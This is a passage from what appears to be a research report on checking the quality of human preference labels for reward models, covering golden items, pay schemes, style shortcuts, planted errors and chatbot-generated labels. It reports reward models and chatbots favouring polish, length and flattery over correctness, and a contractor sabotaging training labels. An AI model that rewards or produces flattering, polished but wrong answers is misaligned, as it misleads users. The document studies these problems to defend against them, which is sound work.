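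The company can respond by raising the pass mark. If it requires 90 of 100, full care becomes the annotator's best choice, with a 99% chance of the bonus and an average net gain of $98. A larger golden set therefore still helps, but only if the company resets the pass mark.

### Bonuses compared with proportional pay

Liu and colleagues analyse this behaviour in general. They compare what the company gets under a real payment scheme with an ideal case in which it can observe η directly and pay for it. The gap is the value the company loses by having to rely on a test. They then ask how fast the gap shrinks as n, the number of items used to assess the annotator, increases.

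For a bonus, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), for the reason given in the table. The incentive to add effort equals the bonus multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of passing. That chance rises steeply when the annotator's expected score is near the pass mark and barely changes when it is well above. Plotted against effort, the incentive forms a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark, and a larger test makes the bell narrower. The annotator stops adding effort where the falling side of the curve meets the cost of further effort. As n grows, that point moves towards the pass mark.

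If annotators didn't react to the test, the chance of wrongly failing someone whose ability was above the mark would fall exponentially as n increased. Because they do react, they stay close enough to the mark that the result remains uncertain. The company has to pay more to make up for this uncertainty, since most people value a risky $200 at less than its average payout.

The alternative is to pay in proportion to the golden score, which economists call a linear contract. An annotator who gets 19 of 20 items right then earns slightly more than one who gets 18, wherever the bonus cutoff would have been. Under this scheme the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Halving the gap from its size at 100 items takes about 200 items with proportional pay and about 320 with a bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can improve on the 1/n rate. These results describe how fast each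 gap shrinks, not how large it is at the start, so they don't establish that proportional pay is better for every small test.

Clear golden items help under both schemes. In the model, for an annotator with η = 0.9, a pair that careful annotators get right 95% of the time carries roughly nine times as much information about η as one they get right 73% of the time. A company would therefore need about nine times as many of the less clear pairs to do equally well.

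The advantage of proportional pay depends on the assumptions that annotators dislike risk and can choose any level of effort. Liu and colleagues show that if annotators care only about their average earnings, a suitable proportional scheme reaches the ideal however few items the company checks. If annotators could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, such as taking care over half the items or all of them, the gap under a bonus would shrink exponentially. Frick and colleagues proved this in 2023 but left the continuous case open. Real annotators can surely vary their effort gradually, but few know their exact chance of passing, so they may not follow the best strategy as closely as the model assumes.

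Under proportional pay, an annotator who clicks at random scores 50% on average and so earns half the maximum payment for no effort. The company can fix this by paying only for the part of the score above one half. A harder problem, which Liu, Cai and colleagues point out, is that proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort annotators put in.

In the example above, each extra tenth of commitment raises the expected golden score by 4.5 points. To make that worth $10, the company must pay about $2.22 per percentage point. At that rate, an annotator who values an hour of effort at $8 does best by taking care over every item, while one who values it at $12 does best by taking care over none. Real people would react less sharply, since effort usually becomes more tiring as it increases, but the company would still need a good estimate of how much its annotators value an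 hour of effort. The bonus with a mark of 80 out of 100 would keep both annotators at about η = 0.8.

A company could combine the schemes by setting a pass mark to exclude very careless annotators and raising pay with scores above it. The two bonus levels in the face-marking experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues partly resembled this. Shah and Zhou proposed another option in 2016, which Liu, Cai and colleagues describe as payment that encourages workers to skip questions they don't feel confident about. On preference pairs, this might reduce guessing, but annotators would probably skip many close pairs.

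## Why passing golden items says little about items without an answer

A developer who uses an annotator's golden score to grade the rest of their work is assuming that the annotator works the same way on golden items as on the others. This transfer assumption is fairly safe for tagging photographs, where nearly every item has an answer. It is much less safe for preference pairs, because developers pick golden items for their clear answers and many of the other items have none.

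Liu, Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that θ, their model's measure of an annotator's care, has the same value on golden items as on all others. That is why they want golden items to resemble ordinary ones.

This advice conflicts with the other criterion, that golden items have certain answers, which excludes close pairs. Annotators are more likely to satisfice, or settle for a good-enough answer, as a task gets harder, so they may take more care over the golden items without knowing which ones they are or intending to cheat. The Prolific experiment couldn't detect this because its other seven items also had clear answers.

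An annotator who applies the same shortcut rule to every item can also pass the golden set without judging any content.

### Where a rule and careful judgment give different answers

A golden item can expose an annotator who follows a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on that item. For example, an annotator who always picks the longer, better laid-out response would always pass an item that pairs a full, well-organized answer with a one-line reply that misses the question. Someone clicking at random would fail that item half the time.

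Choosing golden items for certainty removes most of the pairs in which polish and accuracy favor different responses. A pair tends to be clear when accuracy, completeness, tone and layout all favor the same response. If the polished response contains an error and the plain one is right, some careful annotators will miss the error and agreement will drop. A developer who polls twenty annotators and keeps only near-unanimous pairs would then discard that pair.

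Selection by a reward model can be worse, because reward models themselves respond to polish. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of test items for reward models, gives an example with three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", a different phenomenon, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

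The scores came from URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model that Liu, Cai and colleagues also used to check their method of finding golden items. Their certainty measure c, which can approach 1, is about 0.005 when the correct answer is paired with the short wrong one and about 0.09 when it is paired with the long wrong one. Ranking by c would put both pairs near the bottom, although a physicist could pick the correct answer in either within seconds. The experts who review the ranked pairs see only those at the top, so they wouldn't see these two.

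The way a developer produces the responses can have the same effect. Liu, Yao and colleagues note that earlier test sets often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A judge can then find the winner by recognizing the strong model's style. Golden pairs made this way would be easy to make and have a clear winner, but an annotator could pass them on style alone.

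### Two annotators and a pass mark of 45

Suppose two annotators each label 1,000 pairs a week, of which 50 are golden, 250 are ordinary clear pairs and 700 are close pairs. The first annotator compares the content of the responses, and the second picks whichever looks more polished. The developer draws each week's golden items from a large pool and requires 45 right answers out of 50. The first annotator gets 97% of golden items right. The second gets 94%, because the more polished response is the better one in 94% of the pool.

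With these accuracies, the careful annotator passes 99.6% of the time and the one using the rule passes 92% of the time. The careful annotator typically scores 48 or 49 and the other typically scores 47, a difference too small to raise concern. But suppose the rule agrees with careful comparison on only 60% of the close pairs. On the other 40%, or 280 pairs a week, the annotator using the rule submits a different label than careful comparison would have produced.

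The coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues does not detect this. Under that model, accuracies of 94% and 97% imply a commitment rate η of about 0.94. The developer would conclude that the annotator flips a coin on 6% of items, which would mean about 45 coin flips among the 700 close pairs and about 22 changed labels. In fact, 280 labels are changed and the commitment rate is zero. The estimate is wrong because the formula treats right answers as a sign of care, and the annotator's rule produces them without any.

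The other version of their model, in which a careless annotator responds more weakly to the difference in quality, doesn't describe this annotator either. Someone who picks the polished response reacts strongly and reliably to differences in length and layout rather than quality.

Adding golden items improves detection slowly. If careful annotators are right on 97% of golden items and those using the rule are right on 94%, the developer needs about 260 golden items per person to tell them apart. That number catches 80% of those using the rule and wrongly flags 5% of careful annotators. At 50 a week, the test takes more than five weeks, during which an annotator using the rule submits over 1,400 of the changed labels. If the rule is right on 96% of golden items, the developer needs nearly 2,000 per person.

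If both annotators are equally accurate on the golden pool, adding more items won't separate their scores. This could easily happen, because even careful people miss a few items. If the polished response is better on 98% of golden items, the annotator who always picks it would outscore a careful one who misses more than 2%, and would earn more if pay were proportional to score.

### Adequate labels and considered labels

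A developer might want a label to be adequate, meaning that a careful annotator could have given it, and considered, meaning that the annotator compared the content of the responses before choosing. Golden items test whether labels are adequate. This works on a clear pair, because only one of the two labels is adequate. On a close pair, some careful annotators choose one response and some choose the other, so both labels are adequate and neither can be marked wrong.

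A considered label can also be inadequate, as when a layperson reads both answers about combining two medicines and still chooses the dangerous one.

If a label is adequate, the developer sometimes has no reason to care whether the annotator thought about it. If people really do split evenly over the two goldfish poems, one careful reader's label is as unpredictable as a coin flip, and replacing it with an actual coin flip doesn't harm the reward model. The developer has only overpaid for the label.

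A rule based on screen position also does limited harm. If the software randomizes which response appears on the left, an annotator who always picks the left one is in effect choosing at random. The reward model receives the text of the responses without their positions, so it can't learn to favor the left. The labels add noise to the preference data but don't bias it in any particular direction.

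A rule based on length or layout is more damaging, because the reward model can detect both from the text. Suppose careful annotators pick the more polished response in 60% of close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives polish a score advantage of about 0.41. If a fifth of the annotators choose at random instead, the polished response wins 58% of the time and the advantage falls to 0.32. But if that fifth always picks the polished response, it wins 68% of the time and the advantage grows to 0.75. A language model trained on these scores would then get almost twice as much reward for polish as the careful annotators' choices support.

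An annotator who always picks the left response scores about 50% on golden items and fails at once, but one who always picks the polished response usually passes. Golden sets therefore often miss the rule that does more damage.

Comparing the annotator's labels with a careful colleague's may not help. If careful people split 60–40 on each of the 700 close pairs, two of them will disagree on about 336. An annotator following this rule, which here always picks the majority's side, will disagree with each of them on only about 280 and may look more reliable.

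Some evidence suggests that reliance on style passes from the reward model to the language model trained with it. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the language models trained on their scores. The reward models that were better at choosing a correct answer over a more polished wrong one led to language models whose results depended less on style. This evidence is limited because there were only four cases and the datasets differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect.

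A reward model may also rely on surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (-0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

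But favoring a surface feature isn't always a mistake. In the same study, reward models strongly favored responses formatted as lists, but so did most people, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Whether an annotator's rule harms the data therefore depends partly on how far the model's future users share the preference behind it. Even when they do, always picking the list turns a preference that some people have some of the time into one with no exceptions.

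### Golden items on which the shortcut loses

The best way to address this is to include golden items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the two-annotator example, the one using the rule makes all of their errors on the 6% of golden items where the plainer response is better. This barely affects the total score because a set of 50 contains only about three such items. A developer who scored those three separately would see that this annotator had missed all of them, which a careful person would almost never do.

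Adding more items whose more polished response is clearly worse, so that there are six among the 50, ensures that an annotator who always picks the more polished response fails. That annotator can score at most 44, below the pass mark of 45. A careful annotator who also gets 97% of the new items right is as likely to pass as before.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues built pairs of this kind to test AI systems that judge other systems' responses (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). Their collection, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 pairs they call adversarial, the wrong response tends to have a better tone or format.

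To build the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction and looked for another in the same dataset that was closely related but asked for something different. They paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger answer to the other one. If the original asked for a haiku about autumn, the stronger answer might be an elegant explanation of what a haiku is, which would read better but fail to do what the user asked.

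The researchers then discarded pairs that were too easy. Four evaluators built on ChatGPT judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the rest by hand. To test whether people could agree on the answers, they gave a sample to team members who had not worked on the pairs. Two of them agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%). Agreement was 63% on MT-Bench, an earlier collection of human preferences.

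So a pair can mislead on the surface and still have a clear answer. The results also show how much an ordinary test can miss:

| Judge | 100 ordinary pairs | 319 adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0% | 38.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on both. The reward model's 38% means that some feature of the wrong responses regularly raised their scores. These models are old, and their results aren't evidence about current ones. But the table illustrates how a judge can look competent on ordinary pairs and do worse than chance when the wrong answer is well written.

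The evidence is thinner for human annotators. The readers who agreed 95% of the time had co-written the paper and knew what the pairs were for, and contractors mid-shift might do worse. A careful annotator might also fail because the instructions don't make the priorities clear. GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8% when Zeng and colleagues gave it general rules, such as to put honest execution of the instruction first. A person who prefers the engaging response may have thought about it and decided that engagement matters more.

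If adversarial golden items are harder for everyone, careful annotators will fail more often. Suppose ten of the 50 golden items are adversarial and careful annotators get 80% of them right instead of 97%. If the pass mark stays at 45, about 9% of careful annotators would fail each week, up from 0.4%. The developer can lower the pass mark or score the adversarial items separately.

### Measuring how much an annotator relies on style

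Separate scoring works best if the developer varies style and correctness independently, as Liu, Yao and colleagues did in their test set. For questions of fact, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a copy with a factual error, and human annotators checked that the first was right and the second wrong. Fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts passed these checks. They then produced each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt.

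*Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same test set, explains that the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs, and both answers have the same style in the rest. The reward model with the best overall result in 2024 scored 89.0% on the easy pairs, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% on the hard pairs. It would have scored well on a golden set of easy pairs.

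The same design could measure how often a human annotator relies on style. Suppose an annotator judges a share η of the items with care and gets them right, picks the more elaborate response on a share s, and flips a coin on the rest. Then

```
easy accuracy = η + s + (1 - η - s) / 2
hard accuracy = η + (1 - η - s) / 2

s = easy accuracy - hard accuracy
η = easy accuracy + hard accuracy - 1
```

An annotator who gets 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones right would have s = 0.30 and η = 0.60. Their overall accuracy would be 80%, the same as that of someone who judged 60% of items carefully and guessed at random between two options on the rest. Telling the two apart requires comparing accuracy on easy and hard items. With 20 items of each kind, the estimate of s has a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect heavy use of a rule but not occasional use.

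Researchers still use this test set for reward models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) pairs it with the older RewardBench because RewardBench rarely exposes when a model favors style or misses small changes in content. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to images, comparing one that matches its description with a wrong one that looks more typical of the subject. Its human annotators had explicit instructions not to favor an image for being common, realistic or attractive unless the description called for it. Most pairs of annotators reached moderate to substantial agreement, so some items may not be clear enough to serve as golden items even with these instructions.

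### Planted errors and the people who miss them

Programmatic gold also relies on planted errors, but a planted error makes a useful golden item only if careful people notice it.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested this on people. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, which varied in length and in the kind and number of errors, and edited the results by hand. A minor error might be an invented name or a wrong number, while a major one could be absurd, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country compared the versions in pairs.

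The researchers summarized the judgments as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. The table converts the ratings into the predicted share of wins for the correct answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against one minor error, same length | 52% | 54% |
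| Correct answer against about three minor errors, same length | 58% | 69% |
| Correct answer against about three major errors, same length | 59% | 83% |
| Correct answer against about three major errors, wrong answer twice as long | 42% | 69% |

In the last row, the crowd workers tended to favor a 100-word answer with several serious planted errors over a correct 50-word answer, while the experts favored the correct one. The workers did not check the facts despite two safeguards. All of them had completed over 5,000 earlier assignments with a success rate of at least 99%, and the software made them wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice.

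The figures for experts are rough because the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. It's also unclear why the crowd workers chose as they did. Some may have followed a rule about length, while others may have read everything and believed it, or noticed the errors but still valued the extra detail, since the instructions didn't tell them to put accuracy first. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators were less likely, relative to experts, to spot factual errors in more assertive text. An annotator who misses a planted error may have been persuaded by a confident tone.

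In the first row, even the experts favored the correct answer only slightly over one with a single minor mistake. A developer that used such pairs as golden items would fail many annotators for missing a detail they couldn't reasonably be expected to catch. Larger errors are fairer tests, but an annotator who only scans for absurdities will also find them.

### Shortcuts that no one has thought of

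Like programmatic gold, golden items designed to catch shortcuts test only for what someone thought of in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only the five features they chose, in single questions in English. A golden set that tests for length and lists wouldn't catch an annotator who favors answers that begin by restating the question, or answers in the style of a chatbot they use at home.

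*Style over Substance* (2026) studies AI judges that compare descriptions of people's emotions. A simple rule based only on which AI system wrote each description matched the human label on 66% of pairs, about as often as judges trained for the task. Removing differences in length hardly changed this, because each system's writing had other recognizable habits. When the rule and the human label conflicted, the trained judges gave the rule's answer on 63–80% of pairs. A developer who balanced its golden set only for length would therefore have missed the shortcut of judging descriptions by which system wrote them.

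Testing for a shortcut may also encourage its opposite. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature lost, the models' choices moved closer to people's on jargon and vagueness, but slightly further away on lists and agreement with the user. The researchers attribute the shift away to overcorrection. Annotators who learn from feedback that long answers tend to lose on golden items could similarly start to favor short ones. Balancing the visible items for length partly remedies this problem too.

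Golden items can't test for some shortcuts. In the same study, people picked the response that flattered the user about half the time. A developer may have good reasons to discourage flattery, and an instruction against it would supply an answer key. Without that instruction, a pair that differs only in flattery is a close pair, so no one can mark an annotator wrong for always picking the flattering response.

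A more serious problem remains even if the developer thinks of every shortcut. An annotator might check both responses for errors, reject a response that contains one, and choose the longer response if they find none. This annotator would pass golden items designed to catch a preference for length, because those items contain an error to find. They would do equally well on the easy and hard pairs, so the estimate of s would be zero. On the 700 close pairs, where neither response has an obvious fault, they would choose the longer response every time and submit the same 280 changed labels as before.

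Annotators who check for errors and then choose the fuller answer when both seem fine aren't necessarily lazy or dishonest. Checking takes effort, and choosing the fuller answer may seem like common sense to them. But golden items test their error checking, not the preference for fuller answers that determines their labels on close pairs.

A developer can't test the second step by planting something, because anything planted would give the annotator an error to find. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese, filtered so that the choice would depend on taste and not on detecting basic errors. Four annotators worked on the English pairs and seven on the Chinese ones. Their labels record which piece they liked, and another annotator who prefers the other piece may have read both just as carefully.

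## Evidence of shortcuts in preference annotation

A finished label doesn't show why the annotator chose it, so researchers have to infer shortcuts. Some compare people's overall judgments with separate checks for errors. Others change one surface feature of a response and see whether people's choices change. A few annotators have also told journalists what they do.

### What an overall score misses

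In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how well a single score reflects the faults in a response. They had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each response for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request.

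The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and changes to information given in the prompt lowered it much less. This fits satisficing, since anyone can see a refusal at a glance but finding a factual error usually means looking something up.

But there are other possible explanations. Some people may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them much, because nobody had told them to put accuracy first. The crowdworkers' ratings were also less reliable for factual errors than for refusals (agreement was 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect), and unreliable ratings make an error's effect on the score look smaller than it is.

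The study included a check much like a golden item. It paired a response to the prompt with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the off-topic response lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them seem to have been paying attention. They would have passed a golden set made of such pairs, even though their scores barely reflected factual errors.

Annotators also marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a text false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression and let it influence the individual ratings. Replacing one overall score with separate scores for each kind of error may therefore record the same impression repeatedly.

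Still, people who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the error list. Asking annotators to look for errors before choosing may make them give errors more weight.

### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

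| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the accuracy of the tones in opposite orders. By the crowdworkers' ratings, the assertive responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. The crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but at only 9% of that rate for assertive ones. These figures compare overall rates, so they don't show whether both groups found the same errors.

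The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer facts that could be wrong. The difference in length could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

More assertive responses also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which influenced the other, and some of the link may come from better answers sounding more confident. Deliberately changing the tone gives stronger evidence. In that test, the assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest scores.

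An annotator isn't using a shortcut if they read every word of a confident response and believe it. Telling them to read more carefully won't help much unless they also have the time and knowledge to check the facts.

### Length and formatting

Several older studies found that people tend to like longer responses. The crowdworkers in the 2023 experiments also preferred them, as long as the text didn't repeat itself. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers over human answers to programming questions 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's verbose, chatty style.

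Newer data show that the size of the effect varies. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a large collection used to train reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were slightly longer than rejected ones on average, but that length alone couldn't distinguish them.

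These studies describe ordinary data, in which length and formatting vary along with everything else. A longer response may win because it contains a useful example that the shorter one lacks. Researchers have to change length deliberately to find out whether it matters on its own.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) asked 51 experienced lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. When the lawyers compared two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

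But the better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer. Lawyers who returned for a second round judged 300 of the new pairs. About 66% of the better answers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. If the same share applies to the overall figure of 66.9%, length accounts for about 11 of the 17 points above chance, and everything else about the answers accounts for about six.

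This estimate assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it. If so, any figure above 50% means that the lawyers, despite a median of ten years' experience, chose the longer, weaker answer in most of the reversed pairs. However, regenerating an answer can change more than its length, and a longer version of the weaker answer may have included points that the original left out.

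Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have worked quickly partly because they relied on simple rules such as favoring length. But they don't call the result a bias, because good legal work often needs space to cover unusual cases and qualifications, so a lawyer who reads both answers closely might prefer the longer one for its thoroughness.

### How to tell a preference from a shortcut

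Nobody knows how much people would care about length if everything else were equal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves the question open, but notes that people often value detail and that some explicitly ask for it. A reward model unaffected by length might fail to reward something its users want.

A developer could separate the two by varying both the content of the extra text and the effort that annotators put in. For each prompt, the developer could prepare a short response and two longer versions of equal length, one that adds useful information and one that adds only padding. Each annotator would compare the short response with one of the longer versions. Annotators who read the responses should choose the informative version more often than the padded one. Those who always pick the longer response would choose whichever longer version they were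 shown.

The developer would also need to know how careful people choose. It could randomly assign some annotators to work under slower conditions, for example with hourly pay and a request to note what the longer response adds. Suppose these annotators choose the informative version 75% of the time and the padded version 35% of the time, a difference of 40 points. If 30% of the labels under normal conditions come from people who always pick the longer response, the two figures become 82.5% and 54.5%, and the difference falls to 28 points. The developer can then estimate how many labels came from people who compared the content:

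```
share of considered labels = normal difference / careful difference
                           = 28 / 40
                           = 70%
```

Random clicking would reduce the difference by the same amount, but it would move both figures towards 50%, whereas picking the longer response raises both. If the careful annotators also usually chose the padded version, the developer would have evidence that people actually like longer text.

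A weakness of this design is that asking for a note might change what annotators value as well as how closely they read. People gave errors more weight after checking for them, which suggests this could happen. Hourly pay without the note would avoid the problem, but might not make everyone read more.

The existing experiments cover parts of this design. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and had a language model rewrite both versions so that both carried the marks of rewriting. On average, people mildly preferred less of the feature, which suggests that they don't choose padding and other surface features whenever they see them. But neither this study nor the one with lawyers randomly assigned people to work with more or less care, so the results can't show how many annotators used a shortcut.

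A developer might also want to know what hurried readers prefer. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. Some of them may vote without reading both answers carefully, which adds noise but also reflects how people use chatbots. Votes from people who skim may predict what other skimming readers will like, but they are much less useful for deciding whether medical advice is safe.

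### Labels made by chatbots

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work on a crowdsourcing task, according to Equity Mates' *the people paid to train ai are outsourcing their work to ai*. The workers were writing summaries, and a chatbot saves much more effort on a summary than on a one-click preference label. The estimate is also three years old, so it is weak evidence of how many preference labels come from chatbots today.

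Recent reporting shows that some contractors for AI developers still use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Their work includes rating and critiquing ChatGPT's responses. Two of the interviewed contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happens "all the time".

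One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

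HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarizes similar accounts that workers gave New Scientist in 2026. A worker the magazine called Alice said that chatbot use was widespread and that every company she had worked for had clear rules against it. Another, called Bob, had used AI himself before he was promoted to a job that involved finding others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

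These accounts come from a few anonymous people who agreed to talk to reporters. They show that some annotators use chatbots, but not how common this is. They also don't always make clear whether the task was choosing a response or writing one, and some of the work that the New Scientist interviewees described involved creating scenarios and supporting files.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. That may be true when many people judge the same pair, but when only one person does, there are no other labels to outvote theirs.

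Golden items should detect this behavior easily, because someone who chose at random half the time and picked the worse response the other half would get only about 25% of clear pairs right. A developer with a working golden set would notice this contractor far sooner than a contractor who submits a chatbot's choices.

### Why a chatbot passes clear golden items

One response in a clear pair is usually better in several ways, so a chatbot can miss some of the differences and still choose correctly. Using a reward model to find golden items also favors pairs that are easy for that model to judge. Many of these pairs will probably also be easy for other language models trained on similar preferences.

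When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check their legal answers, its agreement with the intended ranking depended on how clear the quality differences were. It picked the excellent answer over the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good one over the intermediate one 67 times. Some other ways of creating the quality differences, such as using models of different sizes, raised agreement to as much as 90%. The researchers chose the harder version because they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial, but a developer building a golden set would prefer the clearer pairs.

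If the pass mark is 16 out of 20 golden items, an annotator who pasted in answers from a chatbot that is right on 90% of such items would pass about 96% of the time and look conscientious.

A chatbot's label on a clear pair is usually right, so the developer may lose only the money it could have saved by querying the chatbot directly. Close pairs are a bigger concern because the developer is paying to learn what people prefer, and a chatbot's choices may differ.

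When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three leading chatbots from early 2025, the chatbots chose the more flattering response roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If a third of annotators submitted the choices of a chatbot that picks flattery 80% of the time, the flattering response's share of wins would rise from 50% to 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flattery would then add about 0.41 to the reward instead of having no effect. Newer chatbots may favor flattery less, but any consistent difference between a chatbot's choices and people's would enter the data in the same way.

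The lawyers' study also suggests that a model's choices can differ from people's on less obvious pairs. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the three quality levels twice, once using GPT-5.4's choices and once using the lawyers'. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.375, although a smaller version of the model reached 0.611. These figures are rough because each ranking has only three places, so swapping two neighbors lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5.

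### Time pressure and pay

Annotators who are paid per item earn less per hour when they work carefully. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers got £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for errors, and the median payment was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than two minutes and 50 seconds on each pair. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both responses and check each response for several kinds of error. The instructions also told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A worker who took six minutes to do this thoroughly would have earned £6 an hour.

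Explicit time limits add to the pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a newspaper report based on interviews with ten current and former raters of Google's AI. Raters work on subjects including medicine, architecture and astrophysics, and their complaints included tight time limits and unclear performance metrics. A fixed limit matters most on difficult items, where checking a claim takes longest. If raters also don't know how their employer measures quality, they may concentrate on speed, which they can see.

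Insecure work may be another cause. Alice told New Scientist that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning. Another worker, called Carol, first used AI to check that her work followed the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. HuffPost Greece reports that it later became easier to put everything through a language model.

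Strict golden tests could add to that fear. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, an annotator who reads every pair but gets 86% of golden items right has a 46% chance of passing. Copying a chatbot that gets 95% right could raise that chance to 92%. If pay or continued work depends on the test, honest but less accurate annotators have a reason to stop using their own judgment.

More time and better pay wouldn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues could spend up to 20 minutes on each evaluation, yet their median time for comparing two pieces of legal work was under two minutes. Some may have been quick because experienced lawyers read such documents every day. But their choices still closely followed length, even though they had ample time to consider other qualities.

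## Review by other annotators and experts

Cross-review checks an annotator's labels against the judgment of a second annotator or an expert. It needs no answer key, so a developer can use it on the close pairs that golden sets leave out. But it relies on agreement, and careful people agree on close pairs only slightly more often than they would by chance.

### Two blind labels

In the cheapest form of cross-review, two annotators label the same pair without seeing each other's choice. Labeling 10% of the pairs twice adds 10% to the cost of annotation and takes no expert time.

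Suppose the two annotators have commitment rates η₁ and η₂ (the shares of items they judge with care), and a share p of careful annotators prefers response A. The chance that their labels match is

```
agreement = 1/2 + 2 × η₁ × η₂ × (p - 1/2)²
```

The table gives this chance when one of the two annotators is fully careful.

| Other annotator | Careful people split 95–5 | Careful people split 60–40 |
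|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 90.5% | 52% |
| Guesses on half the items | 70% | 51% |
| Guesses on every item | 50% | 50% |

A few dozen double labels on the clear pairs would identify the annotator who guesses on half the items. On the 60–40 pairs, it would take about 15,000 double labels to catch that person 80% of the time while wrongly flagging 5% of careful annotators.

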